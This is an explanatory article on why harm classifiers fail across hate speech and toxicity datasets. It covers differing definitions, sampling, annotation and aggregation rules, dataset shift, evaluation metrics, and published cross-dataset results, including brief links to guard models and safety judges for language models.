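# Why harm classifiers fail on datasets that define harm differently

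## How a dataset turns an idea of harm into labels

A harm classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a label such as "hateful", "toxic" or "unsafe". Social media companies use them to find posts that may break their rules, and AI developers use them to screen what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Nearly all of them learn from examples. People label thousands of texts, and a training procedure fits a model that reproduces the labels. The model usually does well on new texts from the same collection, but it often does much worse on a second collection meant to measure the same thing. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews several studies in which scores fell by around 30 points out of 100.

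Classifiers fail across datasets partly because definitions of hate speech differ on whether a historically dominant group can be a target, and some leave the question open. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "white men are trash". HateXplain, a 2021 collection of about 20,000 texts, counts men and white people among its target groups, so an annotator has grounds to mark the sentence as hateful. The guidelines of the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, also from 2021, place both groups out of scope, so an annotator following them should leave it unmarked. Neither annotator would be mistaken, but a classifier trained on one dataset and tested on the other would be scored as wrong for
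applying the definition it had learned.

### Five datasets that recur

Researchers mostly name these collections after the first author of the paper that introduced them.

- Waseem: Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, labelled 16,914 tweets as racist, sexist or neither.
- Davidson: Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, had crowd workers sort 24,802 tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither.
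- Founta: Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, collected labels for 80,000 tweets as abusive, hateful, spam or normal (the version that Khurana and colleagues used holds 99,996).
- HatEval: Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, built a competition around 19,600 English and Spanish tweets, hateful or not towards immigrants or women.
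- Jigsaw/Kaggle: comments from Wikipedia talk pages, which Google's Jigsaw unit released for a contest on the Kaggle platform. The catalogue of the software library TensorFlow lists a toxicity label and five subtypes: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks.

The Jigsaw/Kaggle data can be confused with a similar dataset from *Ex Machina*. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) also used Wikipedia comments, more than 100,000 of them, but asked crowd workers about personal attacks.

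### From the idea to the classifier

The team that plans to publish a research dataset normally writes its definition of harm, and there is no standard definition to copy. In *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, Shahi and Majchrzak (2025) reviewed 140 publications and found no common understanding of the various kinds of toxic content. Khurana and colleagues break a definition of hate speech into four decisions: which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups are among them, what kind of reference to the group is required (a name, a stereotype, a slur), and what consequences the statement might have, such as inciting violence. Many definitions settle only some of these. Davidson's, for instance, names no target groups, so it implicitly leaves that choice to the labellers.

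The same team decides where the texts come from. Random sampling is wasteful because few tweets are abusive. Founta and colleagues estimate the share at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the label, so a thousand random tweets might contain only one useful example. Most teams therefore use focused sampling, searching by keyword, topic or author to find more harmful items. Davidson and colleagues started with a lexicon of terms that internet users had reported as hate speech, found 33,458 Twitter users who had written them, downloaded 85.4 million of those users' tweets and drew 25,000 that contained a lexicon term. Founta and colleagues took most of their tweets at random from the public stream. The remaining eighth was a "boosted" sample of tweets with strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. HatEval's organisers monitored the accounts of likely victims, downloaded the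 histories of known haters and filtered Twitter by keyword.

Annotation guidelines then turn the definition into instructions. Davidson's workers received the definition, a paragraph of explanation, and a warning that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. HatEval's organisers added a list of examples and included questions with known answers to catch careless workers. Outsiders often cannot check this step. Khurana and colleagues studied six widely used hate speech datasets and could obtain the guidelines for only one.

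Datasets differ widely in who applies the guidelines. Waseem and Hovy labelled their tweets themselves and asked one outside reviewer, a student of gender studies, to check the labels. Davidson and Founta used crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, with at least three judging each tweet in Davidson and five in Founta.

People labelling the same tweet will not always agree, so the team also needs a rule for combining their votes. The choice of rule can change the size of the harmful class several times over. In Davidson, a majority of coders called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all the coders agreed on that label for only 1.3%. The team used the majority label and left tweets without a majority unlabelled. If it had required unanimity, the same tweets, workers and definition would have produced a dataset with about a quarter as much hate speech. HatEval counted the crowd's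 majority as one vote and gave two experts one vote each, so the experts could overrule the crowd whenever they agreed. A team can also publish the votes without reducing them to a single label. Jigsaw released the individual ratings for Civil Comments, another of its collections, and in an example from VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, seven "toxic" ratings out of ten become a 70% likelihood that someone will find the comment toxic.

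Annotators can vote only for labels in the dataset's label scheme, which is the set of labels it allows and the relations between them. Davidson's labels exclude one another, so a tweet that is both hateful and offensive can get only one label. A Jigsaw/Kaggle comment can be labeled both an insult and a threat, so Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists the data for multi-label classification. In *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025) argue against exclusive labels for types of hate because one text can attack several groups in several ways at the same time.

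A dataset's labels can depend heavily on which categories annotators can tell apart. Founta and colleagues started with seven labels: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. They then sent 88 inappropriate tweets out again, each to between 10 and 20 workers, and the workers disagreed about the label in most cases. So the team dropped cyberbullying, which is repeated behaviour by definition and hard to see in a single tweet, and merged offensive, abusive and aggressive. They tried each of those three words as the name for the merged class, got similar results, and kept "abusive".

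In the last step, an ordinary classifier is trained on the texts and their final labels, without the written definition. It learns whatever patterns connect the two, and those patterns can contradict the definition. Khurana and colleagues trained models on the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset and tested them on simple sentences, including some about white people. The models tended to mark these as hateful, although the dataset's guidelines put white people out of scope. A keyword search of the training texts found 746 hateful and 394 non-hateful examples containing the word "white", many of them expressions of white superiority. The models had plausibly tied the word to the hateful label without learning who was attacking whom. A keyword search can't prove this, and Khurana and colleagues treat theirs as a first step. Still, a model trained on this dataset could well label "white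 men are trash" as hateful, contrary to the guidelines.

### Notation, and three kinds of shift

Let x be a text, and let p_A(x) be the distribution of texts in dataset A, meaning how often each kind of text appears. A's written definition, guidelines, annotators and aggregation rule together form its *operational definition*, the rule that in practice decides which texts are labeled harmful. Call this rule f_A, with f_A(x) = 1 for harmful and f_A(x) = 0 for not harmful. Dataset B has its own p_B and f_B. A classifier h is trained on A to imitate f_A.

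The notation is a slight simplification, since another five annotators might have voted differently on the same tweet. Where that matters, p(y = 1 | x) stands for the probability that the label y for text x is "harmful".

Two datasets have a *definitional mismatch* on a text when they label it differently because their operational definitions differ. For example, the written definitions suggest that "white men are trash" would be labeled harmful in HateXplain but not in the Dynamically Generated dataset. *Cross-dataset testing* means training a classifier on one dataset and scoring it on the test set of another. Even a classifier that applies the first dataset's rule perfectly will be scored wrong on every test text where the two datasets' rules disagree.

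Datasets can differ in more than their rules. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) clarifies terminology in a field where researchers had used the same name for different things. Its three main types of shift apply to harm datasets as follows, with prior probability shift called base-rate shift here.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
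|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the texts | p(y \| x), the labelling rule | One team applies one set of guidelines to tweets, then to Wikipedia comments |
| Base-rate shift | p(y), the share of harmful items | p(x \| y), the texts within each class | A team discards most of the harmless tweets before release |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x), the labelling rule | p(x), in the strict version | A team relabels the same tweets after deciding that dominant groups can be targets |

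HatEval's organisers raised the base rate of hate speech in their dataset. Only about 10% of the tweets they annotated contained hate speech, but they over-represented hateful tweets in the released data, bringing the share to about 42%.

Discarding harmless tweets, as in that case, changes the base rate. It also changes p(x) and leaves f unchanged, so it meets the definition of covariate shift too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this overlap by using "covariate shift" only when p(x | y) changes. Under that convention, two datasets that contain the same kinds of harmful and harmless texts in different proportions differ by base-rate shift. If the harmful texts themselves differ in kind, such as threats in one dataset and sly stereotypes in the other, that is covariate shift.

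Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" for cases where the labeling rule changes but the texts do not. They set aside cases where both change as rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Between harm datasets, both usually change, because a new team tends to bring its own definition and search terms. The term is therefore more useful here if it covers any change in p(y | x), whether or not the texts also change. Definitional mismatch is one cause of such a change, and changes in language are another. Yin and Zubiaga note that "Skype" and "banana" have served as code words in hateful posts. Once a word acquires such a use, an old text and an identical new one may deserve different labels under the same guidelines.

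### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 texts, 100 of them labelled harmful, and a classifier produces these invented results:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 60 | 60 |
| Classifier passes it | 40 | 840 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are labeled harmful, here 60/120 = 0.50. *Recall* is the share of texts labeled harmful that the classifier flags, here 60/100 = 0.60. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.55. The same calculations for the "not harmful" class give a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.94. *Macro F1* is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, about 0.74.

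Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, is 90% here. A program that never flags anything would also score 90%, but its macro F1 would be 0.47. Basile and colleagues ranked the HatEval entries by macro F1 because it gives the small class the same weight as the large one. A single overall figure can also hide poor results on one class. In Davidson, the best model had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61. About three quarters of the tweets were merely offensive, and the model handled those well.

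Even these scores depend on the base rate. If the classifier in the table kept the same error rates within each class, and the labelling rule stayed the same, but the harmful share rose from 10% to 42%, as in HatEval, precision on harmful texts would rise from 0.50 to 0.87 and macro F1 from 0.74 to 0.77. Conversely, a classifier with 0.87 precision on a focused sample could drop to 0.50 on a sample closer to ordinary traffic.

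### The same steps in language-model safety

Developers and researchers use three newer kinds of harm classifier with language models. A *guard model* labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and a developer can block those labeled unsafe. In an evaluation, researchers send a model thousands of risky requests and use a *safety judge* to classify which outputs are harmful. A *reward model* scores outputs, and developers use the scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses.

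All three get their notion of harm from labelled data, so somebody has written a policy, chosen prompts, instructed annotators (who may themselves be AI models) and settled their disagreements. This is true even of a safety judge, which is often a general language model that a researcher has given written criteria, because its interpretation of a word like "harmful" still depends on the examples in its training. A reward model's definition of harm is harder to find, since the typical label records only which of two responses an annotator preferred, and not whether harm, accuracy, helpfulness or tone decided the preference.

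## How much accuracy is lost on a second dataset

Researchers usually measure the loss with a cross-dataset matrix. They train one classifier on each dataset, run every classifier on every test set, and enter the scores in a grid with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal holds the scores for training and test texts from the same dataset, and the other cells hold the cross-dataset scores.

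### Reading one matrix

The matrix below comes from *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, 2019), which used four datasets of English tweets: Waseem, Davidson, Founta and OLID (the Offensive Language Identification Dataset of 2019, with 14,100 tweets). Swamy and colleagues took BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text, and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy on each dataset's labels. Because the label schemes differ, they reduced each to two classes. Racist, sexist, hateful, offensive and abusive tweets count as abusive, and everything else, including Founta's spam, counts as benign. The scores are macro F1.

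| Trained on | Tested on Waseem | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | **0.88** | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | **0.94** | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | **0.93** | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | **0.77** |

The matrix is best read down the columns, where the test set stays the same and only the training data changes. On Davidson's test set, the classifier trained on Davidson scores 0.94. The classifier trained on Founta scores 18 points lower, the one trained on OLID 20 points lower, and the one trained on Waseem 41 points lower. Across the whole matrix, the losses range from 2 to 41 points and average 18. Yin and Zubiaga give the range for this study as 2 to 30, which understates the largest losses.

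Comparing scores along a row can mislead because some test sets are easier than others. The OLID classifier scores 0.77 on its own test set and 0.92 on Founta's because Founta's is easier.

The worst result came from training on Waseem and testing on Davidson, where the classifier got 56% of the tweets right. About 83% of Davidson's tweets are abusive under the two-class scheme, so flagging every tweet would have been right 83% of the time. Swamy and colleagues print 77%, which is the share of the offensive class alone. Part of the problem was that Waseem and Hovy had published tweet identifiers instead of texts, and many of the tweets had since disappeared from Twitter, leaving 17 of the 1,972 racist tweets. The classifier had in effect learned to separate sexist tweets from all others, and was then tested on a dataset where most of the positives were tweets that crowd workers had found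 offensive for any reason.

The smallest losses are in the Founta column, where the classifiers trained on Davidson and OLID both come within 2 points of the home score. Swamy and colleagues attribute the match between Founta and OLID to similar content, since about 6,600 of Founta's tweets contain the search terms used to collect OLID. But those tweets make up under 7% of Founta, and the Davidson classifier did just as well on Founta, so shared search terms explain at most part of the match.

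### The first matrices

*Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online* (Karan and Šnajder, 2018) compared nine English datasets from Twitter, Wikipedia and news sites. It used a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The classifier was scored by F1 on the abusive class alone, which is harsher than macro F1 because it gives no credit for passing harmless texts. Scores often fell by more than half when the classifier was tested on a dataset other than the one it was trained on.

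More training data did not make up for the change of dataset. A classifier trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw/Kaggle scored 0.05 on comments from a Canadian newspaper, while one trained on 834 of the newspaper's own comments scored 0.82. The two datasets had very different thresholds for abuse. Karan and Šnajder counted a newspaper comment as abusive if even one annotator rated it above the lowest point of the toxicity scale. As a result, 63% of the newspaper comments were labeled abusive, compared with 10% in Jigsaw/Kaggle. A classifier trained on the stricter rule would miss most of the comments that the looser rule counts as abusive.

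Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt published classifiers and tested six of them on four datasets: Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, the Davidson dataset, the Waseem dataset, and a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims. The six had macro F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.86 on test data from the dataset they were trained on. None scored above 0.51 on any other dataset, and the score fell by more than 0.30 in 16 of the 18 cross-dataset tests.

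Some of these scores are too low to be explained by a difference in definition alone. Three neural networks trained on tweets scored between 0.11 and 0.14 on the Wikipedia comments. A program that flagged no comments would score 0.47 there, and one that flagged every comment would score 0.10, so the networks were probably flagging nearly everything. The comments average 84 words and the tweets about 20, which may be part of the reason.

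Gröndahl and colleagues also retrained four types of model on every dataset and tested each model on data from the same dataset it was trained on. On each dataset, the best and worst types were at most 7 points apart, and a simple model based on character sequences did about as well as the neural networks. They concluded that the type of model mattered less than the data and the labelling criteria.

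Scores from these studies are not directly comparable. Swamy and colleagues counted Davidson's offensive tweets as abusive, and their classifier trained on Waseem scored 0.53 on Davidson. Gröndahl and colleagues counted those tweets as benign, and their two classifiers trained on Waseem scored 0.28 and 0.33. The models also differed, so the treatment of offensive tweets may not explain the whole difference.

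### Home scores that were too high

A drop can also look large because the score on the original dataset was too high. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two neural classifiers with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on the Waseem dataset. In both cases, information about the test tweets had leaked into training.

The first system, by Badjatiya and colleagues, had two stages. A neural network learned a numerical representation of each word from labelled tweets, and a second classifier used those representations to classify tweets as racist, sexist or neither. Badjatiya and colleagues held out the test tweets when training the second classifier, but they had trained the neural network on the whole dataset, including the test labels. When Arango and colleagues trained both stages on only the training tweets, macro F1 fell from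 0.93 to 0.73.

Agrawal and Awekar, who developed the second system, had few hateful tweets, so they made extra copies of them, a common technique called oversampling. But they did this before cross-validation, which sets aside each part of the data in turn as the test set. As a result, copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets.

Suppose every hateful tweet exists in three copies and 15% of the enlarged dataset is randomly assigned to the test set. For each hateful copy in the test set, there is a 0.15², or about 2%, chance that the other two copies are also there. The other 98% have at least one copy in the training set, so a classifier can label them correctly by memorizing the training data. Arango and colleagues report a 38% overlap, which is the share of all hateful tweets with copies in both sets, counting the many tweets that have no copy in the test set.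 When they split the data before copying the tweets, macro F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

When trained on Waseem and tested on HatEval, both systems scored about 0.47 and caught only about 13% of the hateful tweets. These scores are 46 and 47 points below the systems' original scores, and 26 and 32 points below their corrected ones. The commonly cited loss of about 30 points comes from the corrected scores. Even that figure is approximate, because the Waseem scores are averaged over three classes and the HatEval scores over two.

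The corrected scores still overstated accuracy because two Twitter users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem dataset. A classifier could do well by recognising their style or favourite subjects. Arango and colleagues split the dataset again so that no author appeared in both training and test data, and the two systems then scored 0.44 and 0.35 on it. For these systems, changing the authors within one dataset lowered the scores as much as moving to another dataset.

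### Why "toxic" transfers better than "hate speech"

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) ran the largest study of this period, *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize*, with 1,698 binary classifiers. The models were support vector machines, BERT, its variant ALBERT, and fastText, a fast, shallow neural network. How well a classifier did on other datasets depended mainly on the type of model, how well it did on its own dataset, and the category it had learned. Classifiers trained to detect "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" language did better on other datasets than those trained to detect "hate speech".

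One likely reason is that people often express toxicity and abuse with a fairly small set of insults and swear words, which are much the same everywhere. Karan and Šnajder saw this when they trained a classifier on two datasets at once, one labelled for racism and sexism and one for aggression. They gave each word a general weight and a separate weight for each dataset. The words with the highest general weights were common obscene insults. "Feminazi" got a high weight only for the racism and sexism data, and "idiot" only for the aggression data.

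In 2018, toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's public service for rating comments, depended heavily on swear words. When Gröndahl and colleagues added one to "I love you", its score rose from 0.02 to 0.77.

Hate speech is harder to identify from words alone than offensive language, because it depends on who the target is and what the writer says about them. Its definitions also vary more. Yin and Zubiaga consider hate speech harder to define, and they attribute the weaker transfer of its labels partly to this disagreement over definitions.

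Good transfer between "toxic" datasets is therefore only weak evidence that they share a definition, since two teams with different rules could both collect texts full of swearing. Relying on swear words also causes errors when a dataset separates swearing from hate. Gröndahl and colleagues took tweets that Davidson's annotators had labelled offensive but not hateful, and gave them to five classifiers trained on other data. Four of the five labelled between 60% and 77% of these tweets as hate. The fifth labelled 89% of them as not hateful, but this is weak evidence that it could tell swearing from hate, because over 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and its training had led it to associate unknown words with harmless text.

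### Whether stronger models closed the gap

BERT and its relatives transferred somewhat better than earlier models. Yin and Zubiaga describe BERT's drops in performance as "seemingly smaller" than those of earlier networks, but warn that the studies used different datasets. Studies that ran several models on the same data provide better evidence. In Fortuna and colleagues' experiments, BERT and ALBERT tended to transfer best, though fastText beat BERT on some pairs of datasets.

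In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) built a larger matrix with more recent models. They took hate speech datasets in 14 languages, including Turkish, Urdu, Korean and Chinese, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model on each. They then tested every copy on every language, which gives 196 cells. To reduce differences in size and base rate, they sampled about 4,500 hateful and 4,500 non-hateful examples from each dataset that was large enough. They ran the experiment on three open models: LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters, and Gemma-3 and Gemma-4 with 4 billion each.

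Comparing the two Gemma generations comes closest to a controlled test of progress, because the languages, data and model size stay the same. The table gives average macro F1, calculated from the published scores. The last column is for the instruction-following version of each model, which Bokaei and colleagues prompted to classify the texts without fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuned on the test language | Fine-tuned on another language | Gap in points | No fine-tuning |
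|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.824 | 0.508 | 31.6 | 0.563 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.876 | 0.548 | 32.8 | 0.653 |

The newer model scores higher in every column, but the gap between the training language and other languages did not shrink. Scores rose by 5 points on the training language and by 4 points on the others.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that a model fine-tuned on another language's dataset did worse on average than a model that was only prompted, by 5 points for Gemma-3 and 10 for Gemma-4. Fine-tuning seems to have replaced a general notion of hate speech with a narrower one that fitted the new test set less well. The comparison isn't perfect, since prompting and fine-tuning are different procedures.

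GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 0.65 without fine-tuning, about the same as Gemma-4. Its scores ranged from 0.82 on English to 0.45 on Urdu. Some of that spread must come from how well it handles each language, but the datasets also define hate differently. The Urdu definition is unusually broad and covers profanity and insults aimed at individuals, while the English definition refers to dehumanising people who typically belong to minority groups. A model with perfect Urdu could still lose points by applying the English definition to the Urdu dataset.

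On this evidence, stronger models have raised scores on unfamiliar datasets but still score below a classifier trained on the right labels. There is little evidence about the largest models. Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned only fairly small ones, and they say they can't rule out that a substantially larger model would behave differently.

Every change of dataset in their matrix is also a change of language, so the scores reflect both. They checked three possible predictors of the LLaMA-3 scores by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.46 for similarity between the languages, 0.35 for overlap between the years of collection, and −0.19 for difference in training size. Language matters, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. For example, a classifier trained on Indonesian scored 0.79 on Persian, although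 the languages belong to different families.

In a few cells, a classifier trained on a different dataset scored higher than the one trained on the target dataset. With Gemma-3, the classifier trained on Urdu scored 0.82 on Hindi, while the one trained on Hindi scored 0.75. The two languages are close, and the Urdu data had twice as many hateful examples. Bokaei and colleagues also read individual errors and found that detection of open slurs and threats transferred well even between distant languages, but detection of sarcasm and historical allusions did not, which fits the explanation from vocabulary.

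### The dispute over which datasets transfer best

Swamy and colleagues think a classifier works better on other datasets when a large share of its training posts are abusive. Their main example is Davidson, which has by far the largest share in their matrix. Of the classifiers trained on other datasets, Davidson's did best on Waseem's test set, but Founta's did better than Davidson's on OLID. The other three datasets all have shares between 26% and 33%, so the claim rests on Davidson alone, which differs from the others in many ways besides its share of abuse.

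They also cite Karan and Šnajder, who got the best cross-dataset scores from the two datasets in which more than half the texts are abusive. One of these is the newspaper dataset, and its classifier's success is doubtful. If a share b of a test set is abusive, a program that flags everything has precision b and recall 1, so its F1 on the abusive class is 2b/(1 + b). The table compares this F1 with the classifier's actual scores, assuming that each test set has the same share of abuse as its whole dataset.

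| Test set | Classifier trained on newspaper comments | Program that flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News comments | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Waseem | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Wikipedia personal attacks | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Jigsaw/Kaggle | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The scores also nearly match on three other test sets. The only exception is the aggression dataset, where the classifier scored 0.48 and the formula gives 0.72. Where the scores match, the classifier did no better than flagging everything would, though this doesn't prove that it flagged everything. The classifier trained on the aggression dataset did slightly better than that baseline on Wikipedia comments, but not on Waseem.

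According to Yin and Zubiaga, Wiegand and colleagues found instead in 2019 that classifiers trained on the Jigsaw/Kaggle and Founta datasets transferred best, even though those datasets had the smallest share of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues attributed this to explicit language and less biased sampling. Fortuna and colleagues could not confirm that the share of abuse affected transfer in either direction.

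The two sides may partly be measuring different things. A classifier trained on mostly abusive texts tends to flag more texts, so it catches more abuse but also raises more false alarms. Whether this improves its score depends on how much of the test set is abusive and whether the metric counts correctly classified harmless texts. Yin and Zubiaga report a similar explanation and add that an overall F1 score can hide the trade-off.

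Explicitness has more support, because it agrees with Fortuna and colleagues' result for broad categories and with the errors that Bokaei and colleagues examined. But it may be an advantage mainly on test sets collected by searching for offensive words. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) built a test set without a keyword filter, and existing classifiers did drastically worse on it. Their selection method also made the test harder. They started from random tweets and kept those that at least one classifier trained on earlier datasets had given a high enough hate score, so even the harmless tweets in the set had scored high with such a classifier.

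### Why a cell does not name its cause

High scores on a second dataset can come from duplicate texts. In Karan and Šnajder's matrix, the Jigsaw/Kaggle classifier scored 0.86 on a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, while the classifier trained on that set scored only 0.75. But the Wikipedia datasets share some comments, and two of them contain almost identical texts. Karan and Šnajder greyed out that part of the matrix and drew no conclusions from it.

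Low scores are at least as hard to interpret. The Waseem and Davidson datasets differ in their written definitions, annotators, search terms, tweet authors and share of abuse, and any of these differences could lower the score. Karan and Šnajder acknowledge that they observe only the joint effect of different types of abuse and different dataset sizes.

Each cell compares the output of a classifier h, trained on dataset A, with the labels that B's rule f_B gives to B's texts. Suppose h flags a tweet that B's annotators did not flag. If A's annotators would have flagged it too, then h applied A's rule correctly and the two definitions disagree, but if they would not have, then h made a mistake on an unfamiliar text. To tell which happened, someone would have to label B's texts by A's rule, and none of these matrices contains such labels.

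## How the same word comes to name different rules

Comparing two datasets' written definitions shows where their labels ought to disagree, even if nobody has labelled the same texts under both. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) collects the definitions behind six datasets, four of which are compared in the table.

| Dataset | What counts | What does not count | What stays open |
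|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | A sexist or racial slur; a negative stereotype of a minority; an attack on a minority or unfounded criticism of it; support for hashtags such as #BanIslam | Attacks on majority groups | Which groups are minorities, and when criticism is well founded |
| Davidson ("hate speech") | Expressing hatred of a group, or intending to insult or humiliate its members | Offensive words used without that purpose | Which groups can be targets |
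| HatEval | Insults, stereotypes and incitement; claims that immigrants threaten national security or compete for public resources | Hate against anyone except immigrants and women | What kind of reference to the group a tweet needs |
| Jigsaw/Kaggle | "Toxic behavior", under six labels | Nothing stated | What each label means |

The definitions conflict most clearly over slurs. On Waseem and Hovy's list, a sexist or racial slur is enough to make a tweet count as harmful. Davidson and colleagues exempt offensive words that people use without hatred, such as sexist words quoted from rap lyrics. A tweet quoting such a lyric would count as harmful under Waseem and Hovy's rule but not as hate speech under Davidson's. The same rule can also go by different names. Waseem and Hovy wrote their list as a test of whether a tweet is "offensive", and Fortuna and colleagues reproduce it as a definition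 of hate speech.

Two datasets can share a written definition of hate speech and still apply different rules. HatEval's organisers started from a general definition that covers any communication disparaging a person or group for a characteristic such as race, gender or religion, but they labelled only hate against immigrants and women. An attack on gay men therefore fits the definition and still gets the label "not hateful". A dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets uses the same definition without that restriction. Researchers often borrow definitions in this way. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) found that 17 of 30 research papers took theirs from another paper, a law or a platform's policy.

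Fortuna and colleagues found no definitions for the Jigsaw/Kaggle labels, only their names. They assumed that the labels mean what they do in Perspective, which the same developers built. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition depends on the effect on readers, and the comment doesn't have to mention any group.

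### Exclusive and nested labels

Davidson's labels are mutually exclusive, so "offensive" in that dataset means "offensive but not hateful". Other schemes nest one label inside another. HatEval's "aggressive" tweets are a subset of its hateful ones, and Jigsaw/Kaggle's "identity hate" is meant to be a type of toxicity. If a classifier labels a hateful tweet "offensive", that is an error under Davidson's scheme, but it would be correct, though incomplete, under a scheme that treats hate as a type of offensive language.

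Annotators don't always follow the official hierarchy. Fortuna and colleagues found 317 Jigsaw/Kaggle comments labelled obscene but not toxic, 301 labelled as insults but not toxic, and 54 labelled as identity hate but not toxic. These are a small share of the nearly 160,000 comments, but a classifier that learned the hierarchy perfectly would mislabel all of them.

Researchers also nest the categories in opposite ways. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compares 23 papers. Some treat toxicity as a kind of offensive speech, others treat offensive speech as a kind of toxicity, and others use two of the terms as synonyms.

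### Which classes resemble each other

Fortuna and colleagues also measured how similar the classes are in practice. Besides the four datasets above, they used AMI, a set of tweets labelled for misogyny, and TRAC, a set of Facebook posts labelled as overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive or neither. They represented words by fastText vectors, lists of 300 numbers in which words with similar uses get similar values. Averaging the vectors of the words in a message m gives a vector v(m), and averaging those over a class K gives the centroid of the class:

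c_K = (1/|K|) Σ v(m), summed over all messages m in K.

The distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their centroids. It is 0 when the centroids point in the same direction.

Davidson's hate speech was close to HatEval's and to Jigsaw/Kaggle's identity hate, but farther from Waseem's. Identity hate was closer to the insults, obscenities and toxic comments in its own dataset than to hate speech in any other, partly because one comment can carry several of those labels. Waseem's sexist tweets were closer to Jigsaw/Kaggle's toxic comments than to AMI's misogynous tweets, although sexism and misogyny have nearly the same definition. Jigsaw/Kaggle's "toxic" and TRAC's "aggressive" were not close, although both are umbrella terms for bad behaviour online.

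Fortuna and colleagues conclude that researchers define equivalent concepts in many different ways. The written definitions support this better than the centroids do. A centroid summarises the vocabulary of the texts in a class, which is a property of p(x | y = 1) and not of the labelling rule. If two teams applied the same rule, one to tweets about immigration and the other to tweets about football, their centroids would be far apart. The measurement also left out hashtags, so it could not reflect Waseem's rule about #BanIslam.

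The same caution applies to how much messages vary within a class. Waseem's racist tweets were the most alike of any class, while Davidson's hate speech varied widely. Fortuna and colleagues attribute this difference to how precisely each category is defined, but two users wrote most of Waseem's hateful tweets, which alone could make them similar.

A second experiment tested Perspective's toxicity classifier on each class, mixed with the harmless messages from the same dataset. Its F1 score was highest on toxic and offensive language, lower on obscenity, insults, sexism and hate speech, and lowest on aggression, racism, severe toxicity and threats. Among the hate speech classes, it scored higher on Davidson than on HatEval, and lowest on Jigsaw/Kaggle.

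Some of this ranking follows from base rates. Perspective also scored higher on Davidson's combined hateful and offensive tweets than on Jigsaw/Kaggle's toxic comments, but about 83% of Davidson's tweets are hateful or offensive, so flagging everything would earn an F1 of 0.91 there and only about 0.18 on Jigsaw/Kaggle. Base rates don't explain why Perspective did better on Davidson's hate speech class than on HatEval's, because flagging everything would score 0.41 on Davidson's hateful and harmless tweets and 0.59 on HatEval. A likely reason is that HatEval's definition covers claims that can be made politely, such as that immigrants take public money from others, and a classifier that detects rudeness would miss them.

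### A checklist for definitions

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, worked with specialists in law and communication science to list what a definition of hate speech has to settle. The list adds the speaker to the four decisions that DefVerify uses:

- Target groups. Belgian law protects speakers of a language as a group, for example, and Dutch law does not.
- Dominance. A definition can include historically dominant groups, exclude them, or include them under stricter conditions, such as counting calls for violence against them but not insults.
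- The speaker. A slur can be acceptable from a member of the group, and a derogatory remark can do more harm when a powerful person makes it.
- The reference to the group. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but it isn't hate speech unless a slur, a stereotype or a group characteristic links the threat to the person's group.
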